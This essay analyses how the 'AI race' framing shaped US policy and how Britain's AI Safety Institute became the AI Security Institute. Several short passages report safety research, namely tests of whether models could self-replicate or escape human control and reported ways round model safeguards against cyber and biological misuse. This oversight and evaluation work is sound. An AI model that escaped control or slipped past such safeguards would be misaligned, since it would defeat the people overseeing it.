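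Talk of an AI race drew criticism almost from the start. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that it also reflected real changes in what states and companies were doing.

### From a commission to chip controls

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States had to win the AI competition with China. The commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, more federal research funding, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

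In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, President Joe Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. *WIRED* traced much of the work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission. Someone could document a path from a report to a rule through the people who worked on both. That path can be explained without feedback, since advocates took jobs in government and continued to advocate.

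After ChatGPT's release, three further ideas spread among officials: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Together they made denying chips to China look urgent. In January 2025 Axios reported that Biden's senior staff had talked about little else in private, whatever they said publicly about ethics and jobs. The administration was then finishing a "diffusion rule" to limit access to American AI technology around the world. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Biden's farewell address, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead the development of AI.

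Transformer names Schmidt, CSET, the research organisation RAND and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among those who shaped this policy. CSET and RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's primary funder, as the article discloses, and it funds the centre where the reporter works. The article favours regulation and cooperation with China, as a reader might expect given this funding. But it also lists the funder's own grantees among those who helped to promote the race, which makes it harder to dismiss as advocacy for the funder.

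### The same race with a different remedy

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. It begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it compares this race to the one to the Moon. Its recommendations include removing regulation, discouraging state AI laws, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, above all for the military.

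US policy on technology exports largely reversed. Transcend Media Service's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* recounts that Trump rescinded the diffusion rule before it was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. In December the president agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 to approved customers in China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States wins if the world runs on American technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Phenomenal World (2025) described the new priority as exporting an American "stack" of chips, data storage and models.

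The reversal was incomplete. That same May, the United States extended a ban on Huawei's AI chips worldwide while Trump signed chip deals in the Middle East, according to an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The analysis described a shift from containing China to building a bloc of customers.

Three of the framing's four parts survived: the problem (losing), the cause (China) and the judgement (losing would be intolerable). The fourth, the remedy, is to "win", which is so vague that it can be used to justify either withholding a chip or selling it. This vagueness probably helped the framing last, because a framing tied to one policy would have had trouble surviving once officials reversed that policy.

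The race framing also persisted after several of Trump's advisers rejected one of its main justifications, the idea that AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called that idea a harmful distraction. If AGI is not near, the case for cutting off China's supply of chips is considerably weaker. The advisers accepted this but continued to describe a race, now for market share.

The framing has outlasted a policy and a theory about AGI, but it was plausible in 2017 because China was a powerful rival with a stated aim of leading in AI, and that is still true. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that by the summer of 2026 China had spent a year closing the gap with American developers and showed no sign of wanting to slow down.

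### Contracts, budgets and the companies that lose

The Pentagon's request for AI funding a little more than doubled, from roughly 800 million dollars in 2021 to 1.8 billion in 2024, well short of the commission's fivefold increase. Palantir, a data company with a large military business, won defence contracts worth up to 10 billion dollars. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, got a 249-million-dollar deal in 2022. The heads of both companies warned about China throughout this period. In January 2025 Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* put the value of federal AI contracts at over 7 billion dollars in 2026.

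These sums give companies a reason to defend the framing, but they are weak evidence of material feedback. Palantir and Scale made the argument to win contracts, and would presumably have kept making it if they had won fewer. Companies that changed their behaviour after the government began to treat AI as a security matter would be better evidence.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, attributes the loosening of AI companies' limits on military and security uses to the Biden administration's turn towards security in 2024. OpenAI removed a ban on military use of its products in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to national security agencies that November. In February 2025 Google dropped a rule against using its AI for weapons, which dated from staff protests in 2018. The timing fits Meta and Google better than OpenAI, whose change came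 nine months before Biden's national security memorandum on AI. Growing military demand could explain all three changes. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes a wider boom in technology with both civilian and military uses, along with a rise in "patriotic tech" that blurs the boundary between the two.

Nvidia is the most informative case, because it lost a large market to the chip controls. It called the controls misguided and promoted "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should build its own AI systems, which would help Nvidia sell more chips. Nvidia and Oracle, which sells data-centre services, both objected to the diffusion rule. Their complaints may have helped to end the rule, although Sacks already agreed with them.

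Yet Nvidia kept the race framing, arguing that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Amodei, who wanted tighter controls, warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. The two companies wanted opposite policies, but both presented them as ways to beat China. The controls produced self-undermining feedback, but it left the race framing intact.

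OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan mentions China more than thirty times and cites it to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Opponents of California's safety bill and the industry's political spending groups used the same argument. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. If that is right, the framing persists partly because each newcomer finds it useful, which can keep a framing going even after its first sponsors lose interest.

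### "Who is winning?"

Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, report that officials in Washington constantly ask them who is winning the AI race between the United States and China. An expert who answers "the United States" or "China" has accepted that there is a race. Sheehan and Cuéllar prefer to answer that AI is winning, and that nobody is ready for it. Much like a repeated survey question, the question brings each new official and briefing into the same comparison, whatever the news is.

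*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the assumptions shared at the hearings, the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. One speaker warned that adopting regulations China had introduced would harm the public. The warning also associated regulation with China. At a hearing in May 2025, Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell both spoke of the need to beat China.

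The reception of DeepSeek's R1 shows how the race framing can affect how people interpret events. The Chinese model, which was close to the best American systems, came out on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. David Sacks took it as proof that the race was tight and that Trump had been right to remove a burden from American companies. But one could also conclude that chip controls had failed, or that leads in AI don't last long enough to be worth sacrificing safety for. Sacks drew his conclusion after Trump's decision, so it may have been a justification for the decision rather than a cause. Pierson gave the same warning about lessons from past policies.

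In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel about AI regulation with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, said that lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) described Beijing as apparently working through him. The same month, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treated Chinese diplomacy over AI rules at the United Nations as a threat to American leadership. Beijing may well want influence over international rules, but if officials treat even an offer to cooperate as a move in the race, little that China does could count as evidence against the framing.

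The framing did not rule out cooperation entirely. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks about AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Shortly before, Bessent had said that the real threat to AI safety was any country other than the United States setting the global standard.

Chinese officials and experts also read American documents. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant said its opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. American words could plausibly change a Chinese debate in this way, but this is a single remark reported by an American visitor, and it doesn't establish that any Chinese decision turned out differently.

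### Can the framing make itself true?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who worked on the 2018 paper, has since made the best-known case that it can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a chapter in which he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also co-wrote the academic paper behind the Transformer investigation with Transformer's editor, the reporter who wrote the article, and a fourth author. The article called that paper forthcoming, and it has appeared as a preprint, *When the Chips Are Down*, dated 28 April 2026. Rendall and colleagues still listed it as unpublished in October.

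The argument has five premises:

1. China was not racing to build AGI when Americans began to say that it was.
2. American officials believed the claim and acted on it.
3. Chinese leaders see those actions and statements as a threat.
4. They respond by racing.
5. Americans take the response as proof that they were right.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) use "hyperstition" to mean a belief that becomes true through the actions it inspires. They connect it to an older idea in international relations, the security dilemma, in which each state's defensive measures look to the other like preparations for attack.

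The evidence on China's intentions is fairly good. Beijing's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI applications through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring ways to develop it. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close. They argue that the real race to build it is between American companies. Chan (2026), an expert on Chinese technology, told Congress that China is running several races, including one to make models more efficient.

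This evidence has weaknesses. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu say they want to build AGI. The more serious problem is that the chip controls may partly explain why China looks uninterested. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on ever larger models makes little sense for Chinese laboratories because they have too few advanced chips and too little capital. If so, an American policy that grew out of the race framing has made one kind of race harder for China to enter.

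The second premise is the best documented, by the chip controls, the Axios report and the Action Plan. In 2024 a congressional commission on China also recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Some evidence suggests that China feels threatened too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government told leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States.

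It is much less clear that China has responded by racing. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) says the controls made AI development more expensive and uncertain, and that Chinese developers adapted by using permitted chips, better software and models that need less computing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan, but this escalation is over chips and trade. Rendall and colleagues, who want to prevent a race to superintelligence, wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to pursue one.

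If China is still not racing to AGI nine years after the framing took hold and four years after the chip controls, then the framing has so far not been the self-fulfilling prophecy its critics describe. They can reply that it may yet become one and that the danger would be serious enough to justify a warning, but that is a forecast. The more modest claim, that the framing sustains itself in Washington, can be true even if China never races, as long as American officials interpret whatever China does as racing. There are several examples of officials doing this.

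Defenders of the race framing have good grounds for saying that the race is real. The two countries compete over chips, markets and military uses of AI, and would do so whatever the competition was called. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call competition inevitable for now. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. Some defenders add that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies this claim as the usual reason for not trying diplomacy first. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of copying its models on an industrial scale, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company would have reason to do that, and a government would have reason to worry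 about it, even without American speeches about a race.

The United States and China are rivals in AI, but the race framing also claims that one side will win and that speed is therefore worth the sacrifices it requires. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line, because knowledge about AI leaks too quickly and a leader who speeds up often helps the follower speed up too. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed few details of its method, but competitors learned from its success that models trained to reason at length would work. DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the United States and its allies have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, but those depend on factories and practical skill that nobody can copy from a paper.

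In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates what people are doing from what it would be wise for them to do. Cities may compete to drag the biggest wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. Their haste doesn't prove that getting a horse first is good for anyone, including the city that gets it. By this reasoning, even strong evidence that China is moving fast can't settle whether the United States should do the same.

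The strongest argument that the race has a finish line is that AI could improve AI, so a small lead might grow very quickly. Arbel and Tokson expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this self-improvement may already be visible, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering. Someone who adopted the race framing in 2026 for this reason would be responding to new evidence, and would not need to have heard the earlier speeches. Feedback is visible in how officials interpreted events and in how companies with opposed interests borrowed the same language, but a real rival, persistent sponsors and faster technical progress would have sustained much of the framing anyway.

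### What Americans think of the race

RAND, Pew Research Center and the polling firm Change Research have each asked Americans about leadership in AI (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025; Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026; Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). Their questions differ enough to change the apparent answer.

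| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important American world leadership in developing and using AI is, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest) | 37% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or more |
| RAND, same survey | How concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI, on a similar scale | 38% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or more |
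| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
| Pew Research Center, same survey | Which country is more advanced in developing AI | China 36%; United States 12%; equal 18%; not sure 33% |
| Swartz, March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Whether they prefer stricter AI rules at home even if American companies become less competitive globally | A majority preferred stricter rules |
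| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Whether they prefer stricter AI rules even if the lead in AI may pass to China | A majority preferred stricter rules |

RAND and Pew used different scales, so the gap between RAND's 72 per cent and Pew's 43 per cent is not in itself evidence of a collapse in support. Including "somewhat important" responses brings Pew's total to 77 per cent. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. The difference between age groups was larger, with 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over giving those answers and 26 per cent of those under 30.

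RAND concluded that Americans appear to regard winning the race as a top national priority. Its survey can't support that conclusion, because RAND did not ask people to rank AI against anything else or mention any trade-off. When Change Research did mention one, most voters chose to give up some of the competitive advantage. But majorities in the March 2025 survey also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development. Much of the public, then, shares the framing's goal of staying ahead of China but rejects deregulation as the way to reach it.

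RAND also found that people who knew more about AI considered American leadership more important, but were no more or less worried about China. RAND suggests the worry comes from broader attitudes to China. If so, the race framing draws on hostility it did not create, much as the word "welfare" drew on older racial stereotypes.

### An export control on American models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and disclaimed any power to license models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis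 by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the ban as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day.

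Anthropic was an unlikely target for a policy about beating China. It had campaigned for tighter chip controls, and had written in a paper published on 14 May (quoted in Backer, 2026) that it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. According to Anthropic, the government was instead worried about a possible way round the safeguards that limit the use of Fable 5 for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

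The Commerce Department had used export controls since 2022 to keep AI technology from a rival country. In June 2026 it used them to withdraw a product whose safeguards might fail, which is closer to what advocates of AI safety had asked for than to anything in the Action Plan. Officials had turned a tool of the race framing to another purpose, but only partly, because a government would also want to deny its rivals a powerful means of finding software flaws. The episode also set off an argument about the review of new models under the executive order. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), critics called the review voluntary in name only because the government could retaliate against companies that did not cooperate. They cited Anthropic's earlier experience with the Department of War (the Pentagon).

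Export controls also limited what officials could do, because they sort people by nationality. The order left Americans free to use the models, even though an American criminal could exploit a way round the safeguards as easily as a foreign one. If the danger was China, there was no need to cover a British or Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff. A law written for the safety problem would probably have restricted access according to use, security checks or the state of the safeguards. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Without such a process, officials used a power they already had, and the order therefore distinguished between Americans and foreigners.

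Anthropic kept using the race framing, although the episode had given it a reason to stop. In July executives from Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned officials that Chinese companies were catching up by copying American models. Talk of banning freely downloadable models followed, and Nvidia's chief executive published an open letter opposing restrictions on the ground that such models were vital to American leadership. More than 100 companies signed it. Two days later 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow down automated AI development. In September, with calls for a slowdown growing, Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

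## Britain's AI institute: from existential risk to safety to security

On 29 March 2023 the British government published *AI regulation: A pro-innovation approach*, a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. According to Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023), the risks that ministers highlighted included invasions of privacy, damage to human rights and physical harm from AI-powered vehicles. Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was quoting a warning about human extinction and setting up a public body to test the most powerful AI systems. That body has since served three prime ministers under two names, which makes it a useful case for studying what happens to a framing after an institution adopts it.

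A week before the white paper came out, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter in which it asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote the letter's warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, called on the world in a one-sentence statement to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

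Those three executives had met Sunak six days earlier, and their joint statement with him, which Dazed quotes, already mentioned "existential threats". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to this meeting. But the government had announced the institute's forerunner, the £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce, in April, before both the meeting and the extinction statement. The Taskforce had three jobs: researching safety, finding uses for AI in public services, and building up British AI capabilities. When ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, they kept only the safety research and left the other two jobs to civil servants. The extinction framing can't explain why the government created the Taskforce, but it may explain why safety research was the part that became permanent.

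Sunak set out the case for the institute on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He read out the extinction statement in full, then told listeners not to lose sleep over a risk that some experts thought would never arise. He argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could assess threats to national security, but said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Sunak had adopted the extinction framing's account of the problem but proposed tests instead of the pause requested in the open letter.

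A week later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak listed three further results: a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an agreement between companies and like-minded governments to test models before release, and new institutes in Britain and America to do the testing. The Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* called the achievements arguably modest and noted that binding rules had not been a goal.

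### What the sense of crisis changed

The main academic study of this turn is *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025). Cheung treats ideas as causes of policy, so how officials understand a problem helps explain what they do about it, as do the interests of the people lobbying them. The study found that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and to a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung also describes the ability to put digital problems on the agenda as a distinct form of power.

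The sequence of events fits this account, but a study of one government can't show what ministers would have done without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT itself had alarmed them. In her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the chatbot's release a "Sputnik moment". The United States complicates Cheung's argument, because Vice President Kamala Harris used her visit to the summit to insist on the full spectrum of AI risks, yet her government founded a similar institute that same week. However, the two governments announced their institutes together, so the American decision was hardly independent.

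Britain's change was also smaller than the word "crisis" suggests, because ministers added a laboratory to their existing policy. Donelan's department said the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would work within the approach of the March white paper.

The institute's remit was much wider than extinction from the start. Its founding document defined AI safety as preventing any harm, deliberate or accidental, to individuals or the whole world. It set four priorities for testing: skills that could help criminals and attackers, effects on society such as bias and discrimination, weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of human control. Officials had therefore weakened the extinction framing before the institute's name changed. The broad word "safety" let a minister worried about extinction and a researcher worried about discrimination support the same body.

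### Who was in the room

Some critics objected less to which risks were listed than to who discussed them. Before the Bletchley summit, O'Shaughnessy (2023) pointed out in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that the summit was about safety rather than privacy, labour or human rights. He argued that treating AI as an urgent security matter moves decisions into forums that exclude civil society groups, which know most about AI's effects on civil rights, and that marginalised groups and poorer countries are often the first to lose their say. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examined the summit alongside G7 and OECD initiatives and criticised them all for a narrow, technocratic approach that concentrated on managing risks and gave the public little part in deciding what AI should be for.

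Sunak's summit covered bias and misinformation, and he invited some academics and campaigners. But a topic can stay on the agenda while the people who know it best have little influence over what happens next. More consultation might not have solved this. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey drew on their own experience of AI consultations in Britain and Canada. They found that taking part gave critical researchers a chance to speak, but that hype and a sense that AI was inevitable dominated the public side of the process.

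Defenders of the institute usually reply to its critics that it gave the state the ability to test advanced AI systems, which it had lacked. In 2023 most tests of these systems took place inside the companies that built them, and no government could check the results, so governments had to rely on what the companies told them. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) raises concerns about critics losing their voice, but it supports part of this reply. It attributes the weakness of governments to decades of outsourcing, which left them without technical staff of their own.

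But a government can employ excellent scientists and still consult too few people about what they should study. The institute's later history supports this, because when ministers narrowed its remit, they removed the subjects that civil rights groups cared about most.

### A new name

In February 2025 France hosted the third summit in the series and called it the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety". US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing statement, which called for AI to be transparent, safe and trustworthy. Startups Magazine attributed the refusal to concerns about national security and global governance, so it is poor evidence that Britain had lost interest in risk.

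Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, told a security conference in Munich that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), he rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but later repeats their main concern, warning that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

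Ministers' accounts of the change don't quite agree. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but the same press release ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025), but the priorities published in 2023 had included bias and discrimination. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

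Freedom of speech, however, had not been one of the four priorities. Ruling it out therefore makes more sense as reassurance to people who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship, many of whom now held office in Washington.

The meaning of "security" had also changed. In the founding document it meant protecting AI systems from attack, but Kyle used it to mean protecting the country from crime, terrorism and hostile states that use AI. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the institute's new partnership with Ministry of Defence scientists as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would stop working on "the risks of AI" and focus on cybersecurity and crime, which went further than anything Kyle had said.

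### Did the work change?

The table compares the AI Security Institute's founding document and early blog posts with its later posts, its May 2025 research agenda and the spending plans of its parent department, DSIT.

| | Before February 2025 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in the remit | Misuse; effects on society, including bias and discrimination; weak safeguards; loss of control | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse; autonomous systems; societal resilience; human influence |
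| Money | £100 million for the Taskforce, then a promise of steady yearly funding to 2030 if the need continued | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30 |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | By its own account, the largest government team working on AI safety and security |
| Research on loss of control | Outlines of how a developer could argue that a system is safe | Tests of self-replication; tools for experiments on controlling AI; grants to 60 alignment projects |
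| Access to models | Voluntary, with tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release | Voluntary, with agreements covering Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere |

Research on loss of control survived the renaming and seems to have grown, funded by ministers who had rejected doomsayers. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published three months after the renaming, describes plans by the team working on autonomous systems to study whether AI models might try to escape human control permanently. The team had already built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

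Bias disappeared from the institute's remit, but it is hard to say how much research on bias stopped as a result. No title or summary on the institute's blog from the year before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination, though the blog is only a partial record, since a post about general methods could have covered the subject. The institute may never have done as much work on bias as its 2023 remit called for. If so, Kyle's "always" was wrong about the institute's stated priorities but closer to the truth about its practice.

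Some social research also continued under other headings. In Beaumont (2025), *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director praised both a "clearer, more focused remit" and a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. The institute has since examined flattery by chatbots and the effect of AI on office workers' productivity. The budget gives no sign that the old name reduced the institute's funding or that the new one raised it much. Funding is flat at £60 million a year, which will buy less as prices rise.

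The institute's name changed and its remit narrowed in one area, but most of its work continued. In 2026, more than a year after Kyle's speech, Computing still used the old name in the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

The American institute changed more. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) already calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the name Trump's administration gave it that year. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget was about 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The two institutes still kept working together. They tested American models before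 release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reported that it trailed the leading American systems at hacking. This finding is useful both for security and for Washington's interest in who is ahead.

### What kept the work going

Part of the explanation is that the institute's methods suit both labels. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated company network on its own. The result matters to someone worried about criminals, because they could use the model, and to someone worried about losing control, because a model that can break into networks alone would be harder to contain. The institute could keep the test and change only its explanation of why the test mattered.

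Methods like these also create interpretive feedback by shaping how officials see later events. The institute publishes a software kit for testing models that other governments, companies and universities now use. The institute also measures how long a hacking task an AI system can complete unaided, which ministers can track from year to year. Its vocabulary has spread too. In 2023 officials admitted that the term "frontier AI" was contested and gave only a working definition, but by 2026 the prime minister's office was using it without explanation. An official who thinks in terms of the frontier will look first at a handful of companies and their newest models, and only later, if at all, at the older software that screens benefit claims or job applications.

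The case for material feedback is weaker. The government promised the institute money for the rest of the decade on condition that it could show a continuing need, which gives its managers a reason to keep finding serious risks. But it pays no benefits and employs too few people to affect an election. Its American counterpart kept testing models on a far smaller budget, which suggests that money isn't the main reason this work continues. The staff's skills may matter more. The institute says it is designed like a start-up inside government, and its technical leaders came from the AI industry. Jade Leung became chief technology officer before the renaming and kept the post afterwards, while also advising the prime minister.

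Access agreements could keep the companies working with the institute, because its testers find weaknesses that developers can repair. In 2025, work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of them, including new ways to get around the safeguards against biological misuse. But the companies can still withdraw, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

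Bareis and colleagues argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already creating political lock-in. They cite politicians repeating the warning and experts receiving appointments, which shows influence at a particular moment. Their study reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk and wasn't designed to test whether policies had become hard to reverse. The British institute is a better example of lock-in because it outlasted the government that founded it and an attempt to rebrand it.

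### Burnham's warning

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, facing strained public services and a high cost of living (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Manthorpe reported that summer, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, that Burnham's team did not treat AI as a priority in itself and wanted to fit it into its other plans.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was near a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his answer, a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree under Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

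- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

The resemblance to 2023 is strong. Two days before he spoke, Burnham had called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. The same three men met Sunak in May 2023. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Amodei also published an essay in November 2026 proposing tests, audits and measures to pace AI development. This is some evidence that the same sponsors are simply repeating themselves.

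But since the summer, a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline, and Burnham said that its speed and nature pointed to AI tools. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's measurements of the length of hacking task that AI could complete alone, which had been doubling every eight months and by February 2026 was doubling in under five. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes Burnham calling it "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown since he took office. Burnham had shown little interest in the framing and adopted it after the facts changed, as one would expect if he were responding to new evidence.

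That evidence reached Burnham, however, through an institution that the earlier framing had helped to build. He had asked the institute for a letter and quoted to the committee its conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the authors remained "highly uncertain". The link can be traced from Sunak's summit in 2023 to a permanent staff, their measurements, and a prime minister's speech in 2026. The framing and the new evidence are not really rival explanations here, because without the institute Burnham would have had fewer measurements and would have relied more on the companies.

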